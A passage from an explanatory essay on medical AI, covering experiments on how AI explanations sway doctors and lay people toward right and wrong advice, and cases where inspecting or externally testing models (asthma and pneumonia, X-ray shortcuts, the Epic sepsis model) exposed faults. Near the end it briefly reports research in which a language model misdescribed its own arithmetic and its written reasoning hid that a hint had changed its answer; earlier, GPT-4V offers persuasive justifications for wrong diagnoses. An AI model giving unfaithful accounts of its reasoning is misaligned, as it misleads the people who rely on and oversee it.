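| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people more likely to follow the AI but no better at judging whether it was right. Written explanations did best overall (a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone) because the AI was usually right, although the overall differences between formats could be due to chance.

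Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. That threshold counts every mistake equally, though missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole.

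GPT-4V had to justify the classifier's prediction even when the prediction was wrong. It rarely invented a symptom. In one case, it justified a false diagnosis of melanoma partly by pointing out that the mole's two halves had different shapes, which can also be true of a harmless mole. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

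The same study gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The AI's prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, and the prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) reports that researchers described the doctors' expertise as a firewall, and that *Nature Medicine* published the study in August.

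Experience may protect doctors from wrong AI advice less than the results suggest. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could barely lower their accuracy. The figures would not show a doctor switching from her own wrong answer to the AI's wrong answer. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. They were more likely than the doctors to be right only when the AI was right, which suggests that experience does give some protection. Written explanations also had one clear benefit for the doctors, making their confidence a better guide to whether they were correct.

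In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a short answer, as a ranked list of five possibilities with reasons, or with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step version were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their figures for how often radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis only partly support this.

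| GPT-4's output | Short answer | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer. The reasoning made them more willing to accept correct diagnoses, but mainly when the reasoning was flawed. GPT-4 was also correct more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a short answer (75%), so some of the radiologists' improvement probably came from better advice.

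Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after they adjusted statistically for the model's correctness. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three versions were equally right or equally wrong, but this also removed the cases in which the format could make the most difference. The harm from the ranked list is clearer. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time, possibly because a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from considering others.

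GPT-4 and GPT-4V are far weaker than the models of December 2026. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but it would probably give more convincing explanations for its remaining wrong answers.

### Wrong labels and the doctor's own evidence

If explanations do not reveal a model's errors, doctors might still notice them from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with an invented disease. In the first experiment, 105 physicians each decided whether to give a drug to 60 fictitious patients, and after each decision they learned whether the patient had recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as not very sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

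The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. DHInsights gave its interpretation in the title of its article, *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026).

But the labels had also affected the evidence. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because fewer patients in the second group got the drug. To a doctor who looked only at who recovered, the AI would seem right. To see that the labels were misleading, she had to compare the two groups using only the patients she had treated.

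That excuse does not work for the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70% of patients in both groups recovered with or without it. Yet 118 physicians rated the drug at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. A high rate of natural recovery is known to make people believe in treatments that don't work, and the label led the physicians to expect more success in the "highly sensitive" group.

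Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, and they accept that a doctor who knows nothing about a disease may reasonably defer to its classification. No group received an explanation, so the experiments cannot show whether one would have helped. But the results weaken the argument, used by Blackman and Veerapen, that a black box is acceptable because a clinician remains in charge.

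### Why people misuse explanations

Xu, quoted by Zewe, says that clinicians check an AI's reasons against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use the reasons to form an opinion. Written explanations are especially persuasive because they interpret the image for the reader. A heat map leaves her to work out what is wrong with the highlighted patch, but a sentence about an "irregular border" tells her, and she may then see irregularity in a border she would otherwise have thought normal. The people most likely to defer to the AI also tend to need the most help. In the mole study, lay people who were right only when the AI was right had scored 65.8% before they saw its advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest.

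Explanations can also overload people with information, and trying to make them less persuasive can make this worse. A developer might counter a persuasive explanation by adding the evidence against the diagnosis, the model's uncertainty and a few similar cases. But the apartment experiments suggest that, given too much information, doctors may stop paying attention to the patient.

Checking explanations also takes time. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations for the radiologists averaged 189 words, and its short answers averaged 63. At 240 words a minute, the longer version takes about half a minute more to read per case. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day would spend more than 50 extra minutes reading, before checking any of the claims. If she skims, the explanation reassures her without her having checked it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found overreliance in studies where explanations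 were highly reassuring or people were short of time. The FDA makes a similar assumption when it refuses to exempt software for urgent decisions.

Explanations can also put people off good advice, although algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, is usually cited as a reason to provide them. An explanation may reveal that the model works in a way the user finds strange, even when its answer is right. Some of the ultrasound participants called the explanations "very confusing" or noticed that the model did not judge images as a clinician would. Their comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 afterwards, although the model had made them much more accurate. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) counts both this kind of underreliance and overreliance as dangers to patients.

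### What a case on a screen leaves out

Nearly all of these experiments used vignettes, short descriptions or images of cases that participants judge on a computer. The doctors in the skin study did not know the patient's age or history and could not touch the rash. In a clinic, a doctor who doubts a suggestion can examine the patient again or order a test. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how often doctors would follow wrong advice in practice.

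The experiments may also understate it. Their advice is wrong unusually often, because researchers need enough errors to study. The lay people in the mole study got a wrong prediction for one photograph in six, and half of the advice in the breathing-failure study came from a biased model. If a hospital's system is wrong once in 50 cases, a doctor may go for days without seeing an error, and could reasonably stop checking. Participants also don't use a system for long enough to learn where it tends to fail, or to get bored with its explanations and stop reading them.

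None of these experiments measured what happened to real patients. Spitzer and colleagues say they did not assess the harm a wrong diagnosis might do, and that only field studies can show how their formats would work in routine care. To find out whether explanations help patients, a hospital would need to give some doctors a tool with explanations and others the same tool without them, then compare how their patients fared. London's prospective trials would need this comparison too, because a trial that only compared the tool with explanations to current practice could not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the tool's answers.

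### Designs that reduced overreliance

The simplest remedy that worked was to warn people about unusual cases. In the last apartment experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a message that an apartment had an odd combination of features. With the message, people who could see the model's formula were as good at correcting its mistakes as people who couldn't. The message told people when to be careful without explaining how the model worked, which is close to what Ghassemi has recommended for doctors. But this kind of warning can only cover oddities that the software recognises, so it wouldn't appear when a model is confidently wrong about an ordinary-looking patient.

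In another design, people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In the apartment experiment that used this design, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting mistakes. In the skin study, seeing the AI's answer first increased the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 percentage points among those who read written explanations. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend having the clinician answer first, though the order made no difference to final accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis but did little if they came after. A hospital might reasonably have the doctor answer first where the AI's mistakes are dangerous and she is good at the task, and show her the AI's answer first where she is likely to miss something.

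People can also learn to expect mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), 175 students played clinicians and sorted tissue samples with an AI's help. Warning them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. Viñas suggests training in critical thinking, which she told DHInsights has proved effective against the illusion that a useless treatment works. Both remedies are cheap and work with any black box. But a warning that makes people doubt all advice equally would replace overreliance with underreliance, so researchers also have to check that people still accept correct advice.

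## Does reading a model reveal errors that testing misses?

The doctors in these experiments saw one explanation at a time and had to decide quickly. A developer can spend weeks examining a whole model before any hospital uses it, and may find faults that testing missed. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

### Asthma and pneumonia

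The project aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk ones as outpatients, which is cheaper and often safer for them. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another, less accurate method produced rules that people could read. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, one of these rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger, but they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics at once, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma also tend to notice breathing trouble and seek help early. As a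 result, they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home might have taken away the care that kept them alive.

The researchers inferred that the neural network had learned the same pattern because it had trained on the same kind of data, but nobody found the rule inside it. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for instance, the network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that they could change by hand.

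A test on data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die when they get intensive care, and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% is right about the patients in the test data, because they got intensive care too. Caruana points out in the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), that a model scores better on the test for learning such patterns. Data from other hospitals would not help either, if doctors there also send asthmatics to intensive care. The error would appear only when a hospital used the prediction to send asthmatics home and they died at five times the predicted rate.

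In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model on it. The model had 56 parts, one for each of 46 facts about the patient and ten for pairs of facts. Each part adds to or subtracts from a total, which an S-shaped curve converts into a probability. Its AUC on patients kept out of training was 0.858, slightly better than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843).

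The model's term for asthma appeared as a graph showing lower risk for asthmatics, and the model's makers could delete or redraw it. For an invented patient, the terms for everything except asthma add up to −1.6.

| Asthma part | Its contribution | Total | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | −0.4 | −2.0 | 12% |
| Deleted | 0 | −1.6 | 17% |
| Redrawn by a doctor | +0.4 | −1.2 | 23% |

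Caruana advises developers to keep the asthma column during training and edit its effect afterwards. If they removed the column first, related inputs such as wheezing could absorb some of the pattern, where nobody would think to look for it. But the edited value is a guess. If hospitals treated nearly all asthmatics aggressively, developers cannot tell from the data whether it should be +0.4 or +1. The edited model would probably also do slightly worse on the old test, even if it was safer to use.

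The graphs revealed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons, and the project in the 1990s had missed both. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals had apparently entered normal rates as 0.

### London's reading of the case

London argues that the prediction was correct for the care patients received. An asthmatic who gets aggressive treatment is less likely to die than some patients without asthma. The error was to propose using that prediction to decide who needed treatment. London wants developers to ask first which decisions their data can support, then test the model for the intended decision. The same predictions might have helped hospitals find patients who still did badly under standard care and needed more care.

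Caruana accepts much of this. He says an insurer setting prices should want a model that rates asthmatics as low risk, because the insurer needs to know what will happen under normal care. In his 2022 slides, he labels the unedited model "Correct for Actuarial Use". He and London therefore agree about where the error was, and differ mainly over how people are likely to notice it.

On that question, the history supports Caruana. Asking London's question before training a model would have exposed the problem. But although the project's doctors knew how hospitals treated asthmatics, the danger became clear only when somebody read the rule.

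London has the better answer about what to do next. Every patient in the data had received some treatment, so the distortion may affect all 46 inputs, and editing removes only the patterns that look wrong. If doctors also treated the oldest patients more aggressively, predicted risk would still rise with age, but less steeply than it should, and no reader would object. After deleting the asthma term, a hospital might feel safe using the model for a decision that the data still cannot support.

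London's remedies have limits too. He suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple model would learn that asthmatics are at high risk without intensive care. That works only if some asthmatics in the data did not get intensive care. A prospective trial would test the relevant decision, but doctors might send asthmatics home before anyone discovered the error, so reading the model first would make the trial safer.

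The case is a weaker argument against black boxes than people often assume. The researchers could have run the neural network twice on each patient, once with asthma and once without, and seen whether the predicted risk fell. There were only 46 inputs, so they could have tested each one this way. They would have missed some effects of combinations of inputs, but would have learned more about the network than they could infer from a different model's rules.

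### Pneumonia and hospital equipment

A doctor can't question a pixel the way they can question a rule like "asthma lowers risk", because a pixel has no meaning by itself. With image models, testing has usually revealed errors first. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested it on new X-rays from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

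| Test images | Share with pneumonia | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | about 10% | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 34.2% | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 1.2% | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 1.0% | 0.815 |

The combined score was high largely because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. In about 73% of the possible pairs of one patient with pneumonia and one without in the combined data, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. A rule that used only the hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

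External validation found this fault, and inspection helped explain it. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, which it did for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heat maps showed it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This proved that a network could use the token to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network did so. Most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

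The researchers got better evidence from an experiment that varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When they selected patients so that it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as on the combined data (0.739). When they made pneumonia 99 times as common at Mount Sinai as at the other hospital, the network's score rose to 0.899 on the combined data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

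Developers could have seen a warning without Indiana's data, because the score fell when the researchers tested each hospital separately. The Indiana result is rather uncertain, since the data there included only 39 pneumonia cases.

Zech and colleagues also describe a fault, similar to the asthma problem, that external validation might miss. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show one, and a network may learn to detect the tube. It could then do well in every hospital that treats patients this way, yet miss the condition in untreated patients who have just arrived in the emergency department.

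### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained networks on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and of other people from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks the same way and found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

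External validation again revealed the failure, but inspecting the model did more to explain it this time. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to make an ordinary X-ray look like one from a COVID-19 patient. The networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the side markers and borders too.

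The researchers then tested these suspicions by swapping the side markers between a COVID-19 image and another image. The predictions shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is much stronger evidence than a map alone, because it shows that the marker changed the output.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that a network can pass an external test for the wrong reason. In both their collections, patients' positions differed between the COVID-19 X-rays and the others, so a network that relied on position could keep part of its score in new hospitals. They conclude that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use. A hospital could also catch this fault by comparing only patients in the same position, but it would first have to suspect that position mattered. Inspecting a model helps people think of such tests.

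### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers found faults in one of the most widely used American medical models by testing alone. Epic, a medical records software company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with the model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis about every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis.

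The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the company used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. So the model learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

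*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by changing which predictions it counted.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before doctors ordered any test or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% |

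By the last measure, the model was no better than guessing. Part of the drop came from having less information early in a stay. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also did worse, dropping from 0.60 to 0.51. But Kamran and colleagues suspect that Epic's model did worse partly because it used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise after a doctor had begun treatment.

Someone who read the formula might have caught this sooner. The model was a logistic regression, a type that people can often read, and a doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs would have had an obvious reason to question that input. Outsiders couldn't read the formula mainly because it was proprietary. But reading it could not have revealed that the model would miss two-thirds of the cases in Michigan.

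A single test can also mislead. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external validations of the model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Hospitals differ, but the table shows that researchers can get very different results from the same hospital depending on which predictions they count.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model is harder to read than the first but works better. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The new version's AUC fell only slightly when they counted just the predictions made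 before doctors recognised sepsis. London could cite this as a case where hospitals gained by replacing a simpler model with a more complex one that tested better.

The new version still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or send its doctors too many alerts. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found fault with it.

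### Recent cases

The eight kidney rules flagged for reversal in Pollack and colleagues' study are a modern parallel to the asthma discovery. Those rules would look accurate if tested against hospitals' past decisions. But the errors found by reading the model are only suspected until a doctor confirms that the rules are wrong.

Results with language models are mixed. Anthropic's researchers had to look inside a model to discover that it had misdescribed its own arithmetic, because its answer was correct and a test would have found no error. But their methods failed on most prompts, so they could easily have missed other hidden faults.

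In Anthropic's experiment with hints, researchers who tested the model could see from its answers that a hint had made a difference, while someone who read only its written reasoning would usually have missed it. Written reasoning is the part of a language model that most people can read, though it is not the computation itself.

### What each method catches, and what both cost

| Fault | Test on similar data | External validation | Inspection |
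|---|---|---|---|
| Past treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe | Misses it | Misses it if care is similar elsewhere | Finds it if the pattern looks odd |
| The model recognises the hospital | Finds it if researchers score each hospital separately | Usually finds it | Can suggest which cues it uses |
| The model uses an irrelevant cue found in many hospitals | Misses it | Can miss it | Sometimes finds it |
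| The model works poorly on local patients | Misses it if the data come from elsewhere | Finds it if done locally | Cannot measure it |

Inspection works best on faults that would surprise an expert, and testing on faults that lower a measured score. Both can miss a distortion that looks plausible and leaves the score intact. A prospective trial might still find it, because it would measure what happens to patients when doctors act on the predictions.

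Larger models take experts longer to read. At a minute each, a doctor could review the graphs of the pneumonia model's 56 parts in about an hour. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,400 parts to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Reviewing that one at the same speed would take over 70 hours, so they showed only the six most important parts for each of three patients. Experts can also be wrong, as surgeons were when they found the case for radical mastectomy convincing. A doctor who deletes every surprising pattern from a model may delete a real discovery.

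Testing a model requires data from the hospitals that will use it and an agreed definition of the outcome. The study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model needed a team at each of the four health systems. At the developer's recommendation, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases. Small hospitals may not have the staff or enough cases to run such a study.

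Reading a model with a few dozen inputs takes so little work compared with a trial that a hospital has no good reason to skip it, unless the vendor keeps the formula secret. For image networks, external validation should usually come first, because inspection was most useful for explaining failures that testing had already found. A hospital that can use only one method should test the model on its own patients, because a model whose every part looks sensible may still miss most of the cases it is supposed to find.
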